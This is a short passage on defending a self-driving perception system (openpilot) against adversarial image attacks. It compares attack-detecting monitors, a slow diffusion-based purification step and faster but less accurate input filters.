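A monitor can also look for attacks instead of road conditions, as in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. Another option is to clean every image before it reaches the detector, which doesn't require a known failure pattern. Chen and colleagues did this with a diffusion model, which cut openpilot's close-range error under Auto-PGD to 4.98 metres. But it took one to two seconds per image, and at 35 miles per hour a car travels 16 to 31 metres in that time. Simpler filters took about 20 milliseconds, but the ones that worked best against that attack (random resizing, padding or noise) produced errors of more than 20 metres for vehicles over 60 metres away.
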